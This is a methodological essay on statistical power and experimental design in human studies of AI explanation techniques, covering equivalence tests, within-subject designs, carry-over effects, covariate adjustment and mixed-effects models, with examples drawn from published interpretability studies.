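In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images help people predict how a feature map in an image-recognition network responds to a change. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that activated the feature map more strongly. Four groups had reference images: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important part. A fifth group had none. Each group had 50 crowd workers, who answered 18 questions each.

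The group without reference images was right 60 ± 3% of the time, and the group with synthetic images 67 ± 4% (margins are two standard errors). The three groups with other kinds of reference image scored between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5%. Each group with reference images did significantly better than the group without, but the researchers found no significant difference between the four kinds of image. They concluded that synthetic images offer no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the similar scores, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

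One kind of reference image could be nearly twice as helpful as another, and this experiment could have missed it. If synthetic images score 67 ± 4% and another kind scores 66 ± 3%, the difference is 1 ± 5 points, so synthetic images could be 6 points better or 4 points worse. Those differences are fairly large compared with the 7-point benefit of synthetic images over no reference images.

The margins imply that scores within each group had a standard deviation of 11 to 18 points. Trial noise alone would produce about 11. With a standard deviation of 14, researchers would need about 770 people per group to detect a 2-point difference between two kinds of image. Some of the spread also came from the questions, because the researchers used ten sets of photographs and only five people in each group answered each set.

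### No difference found, or no important difference

Researchers need an equivalence test, not just a non-significant result, to show that two techniques, A and B, are about equally good. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. After collecting the data, they run two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out a lead for A as large as the margin, and the other does the same for B. If the data rule out both, the techniques are equivalent within that margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in both directions gives the same result. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction.

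The table applies this to four of the comparisons above. The intervals are approximate because they are calculated from published summaries. The researchers did not choose these margins.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and Saliency, leaves | 0.2 | −3.9 to 4.4 | yes | yes |
| Synthetic images (67 ± 4%) and another kind (66 ± 3%) | 1 | −3.1 to 5.1 | narrowly not | yes |
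| Prototype and Composite, counterfactual simulation | 2.2 | −8.5 to 12.8 | no | no |
| LIME and Decision Boundary, tabular data | 6.0 | −5.3 to 17.2 | no | no |

None of the four differences is significant. SmoothGrad and Saliency performed about equally well on leaves, but the experiment was too small to tell whether Prototype and Composite also performed about equally well.

A non-inferiority test checks only whether one technique is worse than another by a set margin or more, which suits a developer who wants to switch to a simpler or cheaper technique. For example, photographs of the things that activate a feature map are easier to explain to lay people than synthetic images. To justify switching to photographs with a 5-point margin, researchers would have to rule out that photographs are 5 or more points worse, but not that they are better. With a standard deviation of 20 points and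 no true difference, this takes 198 people per group for 80% power, compared with 274 for an equivalence test.

The margin should be well below the benefit of the existing technique, or a useless replacement could pass. Synthetic images improved accuracy by 7 points, so a margin of 7 would allow a replacement that is barely better than nothing. Half the benefit, 3.5 points, is more sensible. With that margin and a standard deviation of 14 points, a non-inferiority test would again need 198 people per group, about four times as many as Zimmermann and colleagues tested.

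The same distinction matters when a technique doesn't beat the baseline. In Colin and colleagues' third dataset, a model often confused two species of fox, and no technique significantly improved on the baseline accuracy of 59.9%. The researchers concluded that none was useful on this dataset. The highest-scoring technique, Saliency, averaged 60.0%, and the test statistics imply that its benefit was at most about 5 points. The conclusion therefore holds if only gains of more than 5 points matter, but an unusually good baseline group could have hidden smaller benefits from all six techniques at once.

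### Rankings from 2026

Recent experiments with people can support a ranking of explanation techniques when the differences are large. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict an AI's classifications of mushrooms or wines. One type of explanation was a small decision tree (rules), another listed how much each attribute counted (weights), and a third alternated between the two. Each participant answered 40 forward simulation questions, some with the explanation on screen and some without.

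For mushrooms, with the explanation on screen, people given rules were right 78.7% of the time and people given weights 65.6% (p < .0001). For wine, with the explanation hidden, people given weights did better, at 72.3% compared with 63.9% for rules (p < .005). Each result is convincing by itself, but together they do not show that the best type of explanation depends on the dataset, because the explanation was visible in one case and hidden in the other. The counterfactual questions, which asked people to change an attribute so that the AI's output changed, provide stronger evidence. For wine, people given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people given rules 26.8%, while the researchers found no significant difference for mushrooms. They would still need to test whether the gap between rules and weights differs between the two datasets. Earlier experiments also had conflicting results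 about whether rules or weights work better.

A ranking can also depend on how accurately people predict without useful information. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, re-examined a comparison of two vision models rather than two explanation techniques. People had originally predicted which photographs activated parts of ResNet-50 with 83% accuracy and parts of ViT-B/32 with 80%. When the researchers replaced the most informative reference images with nearly uninformative ones, people still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Both scores are above the 50% expected from guessing, probably because people could rule out one of the two photographs. The original accuracy exceeded these baselines by 26 points for ViT-B/32 and 23 points for ResNet-50, which reverses the ranking.

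The new order is not much more certain than the old one. ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.0 points from the uncertainty in the two baselines alone. Uncertainty in the original scores of 83% and 80% widens that margin. The published intervals for the baselines treat each person's roughly 40 answers as independent, which ignores differences between people. The experiment shows that the two models have different baselines, so a 3-point gap in raw accuracy is not good evidence that one model is easier to understand.

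Some researchers avoid differences between people by having a language model make the predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, ranked ten techniques that score the importance of each word. LIME came first, but it led the others by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on average. None of the 45 pairwise differences was significant after Holm's correction, and the researchers said that LIME's rank was not evidence that it was better. They also compared six techniques that describe a model's internal computations as concepts, and 6 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant. The best technique led the other five by 1.3 to 1.8 points. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need two groups of about 2,800 people each to detect a lead of 1.5 points.

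Hong and Roth (2026) found much larger gaps in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They had a language model predict how three other models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions, with and without six kinds of explanation. When it predicted Llama-3's answers, its accuracy rose by 24.0 points with the step-by-step reasoning Llama-3 had written before answering, and by 16.9 points with a sentence from the source text that had strongly influenced Llama-3's answer. Its accuracy rose by 3.2 points with an explanation Llama-3 wrote after answering, and by 1.7 points with a fluent rewording of the most influential evidence.

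The results come without confidence intervals, but given the number of questions, the margin of error for a difference between two kinds of explanation is at most 5.6 points if the questions are independent. Step-by-step reasoning was at least 7 points ahead of every other kind for all three models, so its first place is well supported. The order of the two weakest results above is much less certain, since they differed by only 0.7 to 2.1 points.

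Even the well-supported part of this ranking may depend on how researchers measure usefulness. Hong and Roth also trained small language models to imitate the three models, with or without explanations in the training data. Step-by-step reasoning helped in this test too. But for explanations that pointed to influential sentences or words, the gains in the two tests were weakly or negatively correlated.

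## Testing each person with and without explanations

A within-subject design largely removes the problem of skill differences between groups. Someone who predicts the loan model well will tend to do so both with and without the explanation, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of that skill. The design can require hundreds fewer participants, but what people learn in the first condition may change how well they predict in the second.

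### What the subtraction removes

Write a for a person's true accuracy without the explanation and b for the amount by which the explanation changes it. Each observed score also contains trial noise, e₀ without the explanation and e₁ with it:

score without = a + e₀

score with = a + b + e₁

difference = b + e₁ − e₀

The person's skill, a, has gone. Across people, the benefit b has a mean of δ, the explanation effect, and a variance of ω². Let σ² be the typical variance of a single answer, which equals μ(1 − μ) − τ², and let each person answer k items in each condition. If the noise in the two scores is independent, its variances add:

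variance of the differences = ω² + 2σ²/k

The first term is the variation in benefit and the second is the trial noise from both conditions. The between-participant variance, τ², no longer has a term of its own. For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the mean difference must again equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives the number of people:

within-subject total = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ²/k)/δ²

In a between-subjects study, scores vary by τ² + σ²/k in one group and by about τ² + ω² + σ²/k in the other, if benefit is unrelated to skill. Both groups together then need:

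between-subjects total = 7.85 × (2ω² + 4σ²/k + 4τ²)/δ²

The first two terms are exactly twice those of the within-subject formula, because a participant who takes both tests provides as much data as two people who take one each. The third term comes from differences in skill between participants.

### A worked example

Suppose mean accuracy is 65% and true accuracy has a standard deviation (τ) of 20 points. The explanation adds 5 points on average, with a standard deviation (ω) of 10 points, and people answer 20 items in each condition.

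The variance of a single answer is 0.2275 − 0.04 = 0.1875. Dividing by 20 gives trial noise of 0.0094 per condition. The differences have a variance of 0.0100 + 0.0094 + 0.0094 = 0.0288, or a standard deviation of 17 points. The study needs 7.85 × 0.0288/0.0025, or about 90 people.

A between-subjects study would need about 680 participants, half in each group. About 500 of them are needed only because people differ in skill. The comparison slightly favours the within-subject study, because its participants answer 40 items each instead of 20. But even if everyone in the between-subjects study also answered 40 items, it would need about 620 participants.

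Baker and colleagues describe the same benefit in terms of the correlation between a person's two scores. In their simulations, statistical power rose with this correlation, and pairing the scores did not help when it was zero. In the worked example, the correlation is about .74.

A within-subject design reduces the number of participants needed by much less when people cannot predict the model without help. In the earlier example, where an explanation raises one person in ten from guessing to 92% accuracy, a between-subjects study with 20 items needs about 356 people in total. A within-subject study needs 178, or half as many, because there were no differences in skill to remove. A within-subject study also needs more people when explanations help some participants more than others. If ω in the worked example were 20 points instead of 10, the study would need about 184 people instead of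 90.

### More answers or more people

Longer tests reduce trial noise, but not the differences in how much explanations help each person. The table shows how many people are needed in the worked example for tests of different lengths.

| Items per condition | Standard deviation of differences (points) | People needed | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 267 | 2,670 |
| 10 | 22 | 149 | 2,980 |
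| 20 | 17 | 90 | 3,600 |
| 40 | 14 | 61 | 4,880 |
| 80 | 12 | 46 | 7,360 |
| unlimited | 10 | 31 | – |

Going from 20 to 80 items quadruples each person's work and roughly halves the number of people needed. However long the test is, the study needs at least 31 people, or a couple more once we allow for estimating the standard deviation from so small a sample.

For a fixed total number of answers, a test has more power when the answers come from more people. With 3,600 answers, power is 67% with 45 people who each answer 40 items per condition, 80% with 90 people who each answer 20, and 87% with 180 people who each answer 10. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a comparison of research traditions in psychology, also concludes that, in experiments generally, adding people raises power more than adding trials.

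Baker and colleagues show how the number of people and the number of trials per person together determine power. They plot people on the horizontal axis and trials on the vertical axis, then draw lines, called power contours, through the combinations that have equal power. If single trials are very precise, the lines are vertical because extra trials add no power. If trials are noisy, the lines curve, and researchers can choose the combination of people and trials that suits them. In an experiment on reaction times with a large effect, 8 people with more than 50 trials each gave 80% power, as did slightly over 20 people with fewer than 10 trials each. In the gambling task, 200 people with 40 picks each gave the same power as 400 people with 5 each, but going beyond 40 picks with 200 people added little power.

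Averaging over many trials shrinks the trial noise in a person's average but not the differences between people. Trial noise is therefore not always the main problem, even though single trials varied more than people did in every experiment that Baker and colleagues reanalysed. In the gambling task, the variance of a single pick was 0.22 and the variance between people was 0.0225, about a tenth as large. After 10 picks, the noise variance in a person's average was about the same as the variance between people, and after 20 picks it was 0.011, half the variance between people.

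In the loan test, a single answer has a variance of 0.1875, nearly five times τ², so in a between-subjects study, differences in skill add more variance than trial noise once each person answers more than about 5 items. In a within-subject study, trial noise comes from both conditions and ω² is only 0.01, so the noise remains the larger term up to about 38 items per condition. Longer tests therefore help more in a within-subject study.

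All of this assumes that accuracy and the explanation effect stay constant during the test. People learned during the gambling task, and power to detect a departure from chance was high over the first 40 picks, almost zero around pick 60, and back to 80% by about pick 80.

### Few participants with many trials

Some researchers test only a handful of people, each on hundreds or thousands of trials. Smith and Little (2018) defend this tradition in *Small is beautiful*, noting that Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself and that papers on vision often report data from two or three people. Each participant completes enough trials for a separate analysis, so a study of six people amounts to six replications. Separate analyses also prevent some mistakes that averaging can cause. If people grasp a rule suddenly but at different moments, their average learning curve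 rises smoothly even though nobody learned gradually.

Simulation tests are less suited to this approach than experiments on vision, because a right or wrong answer contains little information. To detect a 10-point gain in one person whose accuracy is about 65%, researchers need roughly 360 items with the explanation and 360 without it. At ten seconds per item, that takes two hours, and detecting a 5-point gain takes eight. Smith and Little also limit their argument to experiments where one trial doesn't strongly affect the next, and they favour practised observers whose performance has settled. People in a simulation test are often still learning how the model behaves, and that learning may be what the researchers want to study.

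The usual objection is that results from a few people generalize poorly to everyone else. Suppose five people took the test in the worked example with unlimited items, so that we knew each person's benefit exactly. Because benefits have a standard deviation of 10 points across people, the 95% confidence interval for the average benefit would still extend about 12 points to either side.

One reply is to ask how many people benefit, not how large the average benefit is. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* recommends testing the effect separately in each participant, then estimating the share of the population that would show it. According to *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, this estimate depends mainly on the number of trials per person, while the power of an ordinary test of the mean depends mainly on the number of people. A small sample still leaves the share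 very uncertain. If five out of five randomly chosen people show a benefit, we can be 95% confident only that at least about half of the population would. Smith and Little themselves accept that questions about populations call for larger samples.

According to *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, researchers lose little by testing fewer people on more trials each if everyone's true effect goes in the same direction. In that case, a small average effect implies that people differ little. A shared direction is plausible for many basic effects in psychology, such as people taking longer to name the ink colour of a word when the word names a different colour. It is doubtful for explanations, because there are signs that some people gain nothing from them or do worse. In the worked example, the explanation lowers accuracy for about 31% of people if benefits follow a normal distribution.

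In *When Average is Over*, Holcombe (2021) criticises researchers who test few people because they ignore such differences even when their data suggest them. In two studies of the flash-lag effect, an illusion in which a moving object seems to be ahead of a flash that appears right beside it, 4 of 25 and 3 of 24 participants showed the opposite effect. Neither paper discussed whether these were real exceptions or noise. But testing each person separately can produce false exceptions. If an explanation has no effect on any of 20 people and researchers test each one at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to do significantly worse with it. Holcombe therefore recommends modelling all the participants together, which can distinguish real differences from trial noise.

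### What people carry into the second condition

Practice with feedback can change accuracy far more than an explanation does. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had people predict a model that answers questions about images. Some predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, and others predicted the exact answer. Each person made predictions for 50 training images and then 50 test images. Some people in each task were shown what the model did after each training prediction. On the test images, they were 13 percentage points more accurate than the others at predicting whether the model would be correct, and they predicted its exact answer 51% of the time instead of 21%. None of the three kinds of explanation made a significant difference.

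If the same people had first predicted the model's output without explanations, received feedback, and then predicted it with explanations, their scores would have risen sharply even though the explanations did little. Because familiarity with the model "would leak over" into another task, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used each of their 280 participants only once, which slowed recruitment.

Fatigue has the opposite effect and could make a helpful explanation look useless if the explained items always came last. Predicting exact answers for 100 images took about 24 minutes on average, and a second condition would roughly double that.

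People may also remember what an explanation taught them after it has disappeared. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a particular nutrient. When a simulated AI gave both a recommendation and an explanation, people chose better immediately but did no better on a later question about the same fact, which they answered without help. When it gave only the explanation, they also did better on the later question. The researchers think people process an explanation more deeply when they have to work out the answer themselves. A simulation test also hides the answer, so people are likely to retain what they learn from explanations there too.

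Gajos and Mamykina could still test each person in several conditions because they randomly assigned a different set of nutrition facts to each condition. Learning that avocados contain a lot of fat does not help someone compare the protein in beans. But in a simulation test on a single model, someone who learns from an explanation that the loan model relies mostly on debt can use that knowledge for every later applicant. Researchers could use a different loan model in each condition, but they would then have to vary which model people see with explanations, in case one is easier to predict.

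People who see both conditions can guess the purpose of the study. When an explanation appears halfway through, they may concentrate harder because they think it should help. Paying them for correct predictions in both conditions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Order and items

If everyone takes the two tests in the same order, the effect of the explanation can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changes between the tests. Suppose an explanation raises scores by 5 points, and practice raises scores on the second test by 4. The measured effect of the explanation is 9 points if everyone starts without it, but 1 point if everyone starts with it. Hong and Roth's 28 participants and Hase and Bansal's students all made predictions without explanations first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the changes in their accuracy.

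The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which a random half of the participants start with the explanation and the other half start without it. In the example, the measured effects of 9 and 1 average to 5, the true effect. Averaging cancels any change that affects the second test equally in both orders.

Counterbalancing does not remove carry-over that occurs in only one order. Suppose explanations raise scores by 5 points and practice raises scores on the second test by 4 points. If people who see the explanations first also do 3 points better on the later test without them, their measured effect is 5 − 4 − 3 = −2 points. The measured effect in the other order is 5 + 4 = 9 points. The average over both orders is 3.5 points, so the study underestimates the effect by 1.5 points, which is half the carry-over.

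Researchers can look for carry-over by adding up each person's two scores and comparing the totals between the two orders. But this compares different people, so differences in skill can again hide the effect. With 90 people and the figures from the worked example, the comparison could reliably detect only a carry-over of at least about 26 points, so a non-significant result is very weak evidence that there is no carry-over. Researchers could instead analyse only the first test, which no earlier explanation can have affected, but that leaves them with a between-subjects study of 45 people per group.

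Medical researchers deal with carry-over by leaving a gap between treatments until the first has worn off. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, an article on trials of pain treatments, warns that this may not be possible when a treatment has lasting effects. Useful knowledge about a model should last, so this approach suits only explanations that people must consult again for each item.

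Another option is to leave until last any condition whose effects could carry over to the others. *PILOT* (2025), a study of three interfaces for controlling social media feeds, had all ten participants begin with the simplest interface, because the richer ones could have changed how they used it. Only the order of the other two varied. The researchers acknowledge that order effects remained.

The items also need attention. If people predict the same 20 applications twice, they may remember their first answers or simply have more time to think. If they predict different applications, one set may be easier. With two matched sets, A and B, researchers can vary both the order of the conditions and the set that goes with each. *PrivacyMotiv* (2025) used this arrangement to compare two ways of reviewing apps for privacy problems. A simulation test would need the following four groups:

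| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | set A, no explanation | set B, explanation |
| 2 | set A, explanation | set B, no explanation |
| 3 | set B, no explanation | set A, explanation |
| 4 | set B, explanation | set A, no explanation |

Matched items have the same structure but different content. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment on when people should confirm an AI agent's steps, used one shopping task about office supplies and another about fitness items. Varying the order of items within a test is also useful. In *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025), everyone saw the images in the same order, so the researchers could not tell whether a change in accuracy came from practice or from the images.

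If carry-over seems unavoidable, researchers can use two groups that both take the first test without explanations, then give only one group explanations on the second test. Nobody sees an explanation before a test without them, so there is no carry-over. Both groups get the same practice, so subtracting the gain of the group without explanations from the gain of the other group leaves the explanation effect. With the figures from the worked example, this design needs about 300 people, more than three times as many as a counterbalanced study but less than half as many as a study with two groups and a single test.

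### Mixing the two designs

Researchers can vary some factors within each person and others between people. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) did this with 796 people in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. Participants saw charts of the features that two models used to predict Airbnb prices. They then judged which model would be more accurate on new listings, but did not predict the models' outputs.

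Each person saw only one of four kinds of chart and one of two versions of the data, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from one kind of chart to another. Each person made ten comparisons in random order, with the number of features shown varying from 1 to 19. Differences in skill between people therefore affect the comparison between kinds of chart, but largely cancel out when comparing charts with few features to charts with many. The researchers found no evidence that the number of features mattered.

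One kind of chart was a placebo that looked like the others but showed random numbers. With one version of the data, people who saw these charts were still right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which was the right choice in 6 of the 10 comparisons. People who saw charts from SHAP, a widely used explanation technique, were right 69.5% of the time, which is 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than the placebo.

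A placebo would also make it harder for participants in a within-subject simulation test to guess which condition should help. But a placebo made of random numbers may mislead people, so researchers who want to know whether an explanation is better than nothing still need a condition with no explanation.

### Regression to the mean

People who score low partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next test, even with a useless explanation. The size of this effect, called regression to the mean, depends on how much of the variance in scores reflects true differences in skill:

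expected second score = mean + share of true variance × (first score − mean)

In the worked example, 81% of the variance in scores without the explanation reflects true differences between participants. Someone who scores 45% on the first 20 items will average about 49% on another 20, even without practice or an explanation. With only 5 items, the share falls to 52%, and someone who scores 40% will average about 52% on the second test.

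Regression to the mean produces a false pattern even when researchers do not select people by their first scores. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the change between two scores almost always correlates with the first score, usually negatively. In the worked example, the correlation would be about −.25 even though benefit is unrelated to skill. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the explanation most helps people who predict poorly.

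The same problem arises when two randomly formed groups start out unequal. Suppose the explanation has no effect, and the group that will receive it scores 6 points lower than the other group on a 20-item baseline test. About 4.9 points of this gap are a true difference in skill, and the rest is trial noise. On the second test, the group with the explanation will score 4.9 points lower on average, so the explanation looks harmful. If researchers compare gains instead, this group will have gained 1.1 points more than the other, so the explanation looks helpful. Comparing gains overcorrects for an unequal start, as Clifton and Clifton point out.

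### A baseline test as a covariate

The correct adjustment lies between these two comparisons. Analysis of covariance estimates from the data how strongly the first score predicts the second:

second score = constant + slope × baseline score + explanation effect

The explanation effect applies only to the group that received the explanation. In the example above, the slope is 0.81, so the unequal start accounts for 0.81 × 6 = 4.9 points of the final gap, and the analysis correctly estimates an effect of zero. Comparing only second scores is the same as setting the slope to 0, and comparing gains is the same as setting it to 1.

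The adjustment also raises power, because it removes the variation in scores that the baseline predicts. If the two scores correlate at r, the required number of people falls by a fraction of about r². *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* reports that correlations between patients' answers to health questionnaires before and after treatment are mostly between .4 and .6. A correlation of .5 reduces the required sample by about 25%.

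A baseline simulation test may reduce the number of participants a study needs. In the worked example, a 20-item baseline test reduces it from about 680 to 276, and a 5-item test reduces it to about 424. A within-subject study would need only 90, but the baseline test is a good compromise if carry-over is likely. Its items should differ from those in the main test, and everyone should take it before seeing an explanation. Researchers can also use the baseline scores to form the groups, by sorting people into bands of similar accuracy and randomly dividing each band between the conditions.

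*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both the value of adjusting for differences between participants and a way it can go wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 418 people to five introductions to an AI that detects skin cancer. One group received little information. Another saw examples and learned that small distortions of a photograph, such as blurring, could change the AI's output a great deal. After judging 15 of the AI's predictions, the second group trusted the AI more than the first, by 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = .020). When the researchers adjusted for five characteristics of the participants, the gap fell to 0.044 and was no longer significant (p = .115). They concluded that the groups had differed from the start.

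Chance differences probably account for part of the gap. The only characteristic that clearly predicted overall trust was people's general tendency to trust AI, which Ventura and colleagues had measured before the introductions. But adjustment shrank the gap by only about a third, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from about −0.01 to 0.10, so the data are consistent both with no effect and with one as large as the original estimate. The gap in trust in individual predictions hardly changed, falling from 0.063 to 0.057, and remained significant.

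Two of the five characteristics were also not baseline measures. The researchers asked about familiarity with similar AI systems only after the task, and they used the time people took to complete the study as a measure of effort. An introduction can affect completion time, which did differ somewhat between the groups. Adjusting for something that the introduction changed can remove part of the introduction's effect. A prediction test given before people see any explanation avoids this problem.

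## Choosing numbers of people and items, and analysing the data

If 20 people each predict the loan model's output for 50 applications, researchers have 1,000 answers, but these contain much less information than one answer each from 1,000 people. Some people predict the model better than others, so answers from the same person tend to be more alike in accuracy than answers from different people. After the first few dozen, another answer from the same person adds little information about how well people in general predict the model.

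### What repeated answers are worth

The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance of a mean, compared with the same number of independent answers:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of answers per person. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance of a single answer that comes from differences between people, or τ²/(μ(1 − μ)). The variance of a person's score is τ² + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/k. Dividing this by μ(1 − μ)/k, the variance for k independent answers, gives the formula for the design effect.

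Suppose again that mean accuracy in the loan test is 65% and that true accuracy varies between participants with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then ρ is 0.04/0.2275, or 0.176. With 50 answers per person, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.176, or 9.6, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 104 independent ones.

| How 1,000 answers arise | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error (points) |
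|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 1 answer each | 1.0 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 200 people, 5 answers each | 1.7 | 587 | 3.9 |
| 50 people, 20 answers each | 4.3 | 230 | 6.2 |
| 20 people, 50 answers each | 9.6 | 104 | 9.2 |

A researcher who ignores the clustering will report a margin of 3.0 points in every row. In the last row, an interval that narrow would contain the true mean in only 47% of studies instead of 95%. If the researcher compares two such groups and the explanation has no effect, the difference between them will still be statistically significant more than half the time.

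In a within-subject study, differences in skill largely cancel out, so ignoring the clustering of answers by person does less harm. With 90 people who each answer 20 items in each condition, pooling all the answers gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the explanation effect. The correct figure is 1.8 points if the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 1.4 points if everyone benefits equally. Pooling can therefore make the confidence interval too narrow or too wide.

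### People and items are both samples

Researchers usually want their results to hold for other inputs as well as other people. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the example of a memory experiment whose results should apply to words beyond those on the list. Psychologists often average over the words and analyse only the differences between people. Judd and colleagues warn that this seriously inflates the false positive rate if the conclusion is meant to cover new words, and they suspect it explains many failures to replicate.

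An explanation can help more on some items than on others, just as it can help some people more than others. Write ν² for the variance between items in the explanation effect. Suppose that N people answer the same K items, half with the explanation and half without, and that each item appears equally often in both conditions. With σ² for the variance of a single person's answer, the estimated effect has a variance of approximately:

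ω²/N + ν²/K + 4σ²/(N × K)

Adding people reduces the first and third terms but not the second. The next table shows the power to detect a 5-point effect when ω and ν are both 10 points and σ² is 0.1875, as in the earlier within-subject example.

| Items in total | 90 people | 360 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 30% | 35% |
| 20 | 34% | 51% | 61% |
| 40 | 55% | 79% | 89% |
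| 80 | 77% | 96% | 99% |

With 20 items, power never exceeds 61%, however many people take part. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants*, showed that when everyone responds to the same items, adding people typically raises power only towards a maximum that depends on the items and may be low. The earlier calculation that 90 people with 20 items per condition give 80% power applies only to conclusions about those 40 applications. The table shows that the same design has 55% power for conclusions about loan applications in general.

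How much this matters depends on how large ν is compared with the average effect. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words. People reacted 16 milliseconds faster when a similar string had flashed up first. This benefit varied little between words, with a standard deviation of about 4 milliseconds, so 20 words were enough for almost 100% power with all 1,020 people. The effect of explanations probably varies more between items, since a list of influential words may make the AI's answer easy to predict for one film review but be useless for a sarcastic one.

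### The same items for everyone, or different ones

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed everyone the same apartments because a random selection for each person would have added noise and reduced power. The gain can be small. If the difficulty of the loan applications has a standard deviation of 20 points, giving everyone the same 20 applications in a between-subjects study lowers the variance of people's scores by only about 4%, because most of that variance comes from differences in skill.

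Giving each person different items helps more if the result should apply to new items. If each of the 90 people in the table got their own random 40 applications from a large pool, ν² would be spread over thousands of applications, and power would return to about 80% without more people or more work per person.

Researchers may not have a large pool of items, because they have to check each one by hand or choose items so that the model is right on half of them. A compromise is to divide the pool into several sets and give each set to some of the participants in every condition. Each item still gets enough answers for researchers to see whether it is too easy or badly worded. Repeating the same few items makes sense if only those items matter, as with the ten standard cases a bank uses to train its staff.

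### A model of single answers

A logistic mixed-effects model deals with people and items in one analysis. It describes the log-odds that participant i correctly predicts the model's output on item j:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁x + uᵢ + wᵢx + vⱼ

The variable x is 1 if the participant sees the explanation and 0 otherwise. The values in this table are invented but roughly match the loan example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
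|---|---|---|
| β₀ = 0.62 | A typical participant on a typical item, without the explanation | 65% accuracy |
| β₁ = 0.23 | The explanation effect for a typical participant | Accuracy rises from 65% to 70% |
| uᵢ, standard deviation 0.9 | The participant's skill without the explanation | 82% for someone one standard deviation better than typical, 43% for someone one worse |
| vⱼ, standard deviation 0.8 | How easy the item is | 81% on an item one standard deviation easier, 46% on one harder |
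| wᵢ, standard deviation 0.45 | How much more or less than usual the explanation helps this participant | With the explanation, 79% for someone who benefits more, 60% for someone who benefits less |

The variances of uᵢ and wᵢ on the log-odds scale are τ² and ω². The model can also estimate whether uᵢ and wᵢ are correlated, as they would be if participants who predict poorly without explanations benefit most from them. It has no separate term for trial noise, because the log-odds set the probability that each answer is correct, and that probability determines how much answers vary by chance.

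Judd and colleagues point out that the meaning of uᵢ depends on how x is coded. If researchers use −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, uᵢ becomes a person's average skill across both conditions. A paper that reports the variance of uᵢ without the coding is therefore ambiguous.

Researchers also need to convert the effect from log-odds back into percentage points. In this example, a typical participant gains 5 points on a typical item, but the average gain over all participants and items is only about 4, because the same change in log-odds adds fewer points when accuracy is very high or very low. To get the difference in mean accuracy, researchers should predict each participant's accuracy on each item with and without the explanation, then average the differences.

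### When a model leaves out a source of variation

Without wᵢ, the model assumes that the explanation helps everyone equally (in log-odds) and treats variation in benefit as trial noise, so the standard error of the explanation effect is too small. If the average effect is zero but individual effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, a within-subject study with 20 items per condition would find a significant effect about 11% of the time instead of 5%. With 80 items per condition, the rate would be more than 25%. Longer tests raise this false-positive rate because they reduce trial noise but not the variation in benefit between people.

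Researchers can avoid this with a simpler analysis, in which they subtract each person's score without the explanation from their score with it and run an ordinary t-test on the differences. These differences vary more when people benefit unequally. The t-test still ignores variation between items. In a between-subjects study, each person is in only one condition, so researchers cannot separate wᵢ from uᵢ, and a participant intercept is enough.

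The corresponding term for items is easy to forget. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) tested MACO, a new technique for generating synthetic images that show what a network responds to. As in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants chose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph the network responded to more strongly. One group saw no synthetic images, one saw images from an older technique, and two saw images from versions of MACO. The questions covered 19 classes of object, such as peacocks and cowboy boots.

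The researchers' model had intercepts for participants and classes, but it assumed that MACO's advantage was the same for every class. The less successful version of MACO beat the older technique by 0.43 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.13 (p = .005). If that advantage varied between classes with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for classes in general would be √(0.13² + 0.5²/19), or 0.17. The advantage would then be 2.5 standard errors, just below the 2.57 needed for significance in Tukey's test with four groups. The same version's advantage over no images, 0.69, would remain significant.

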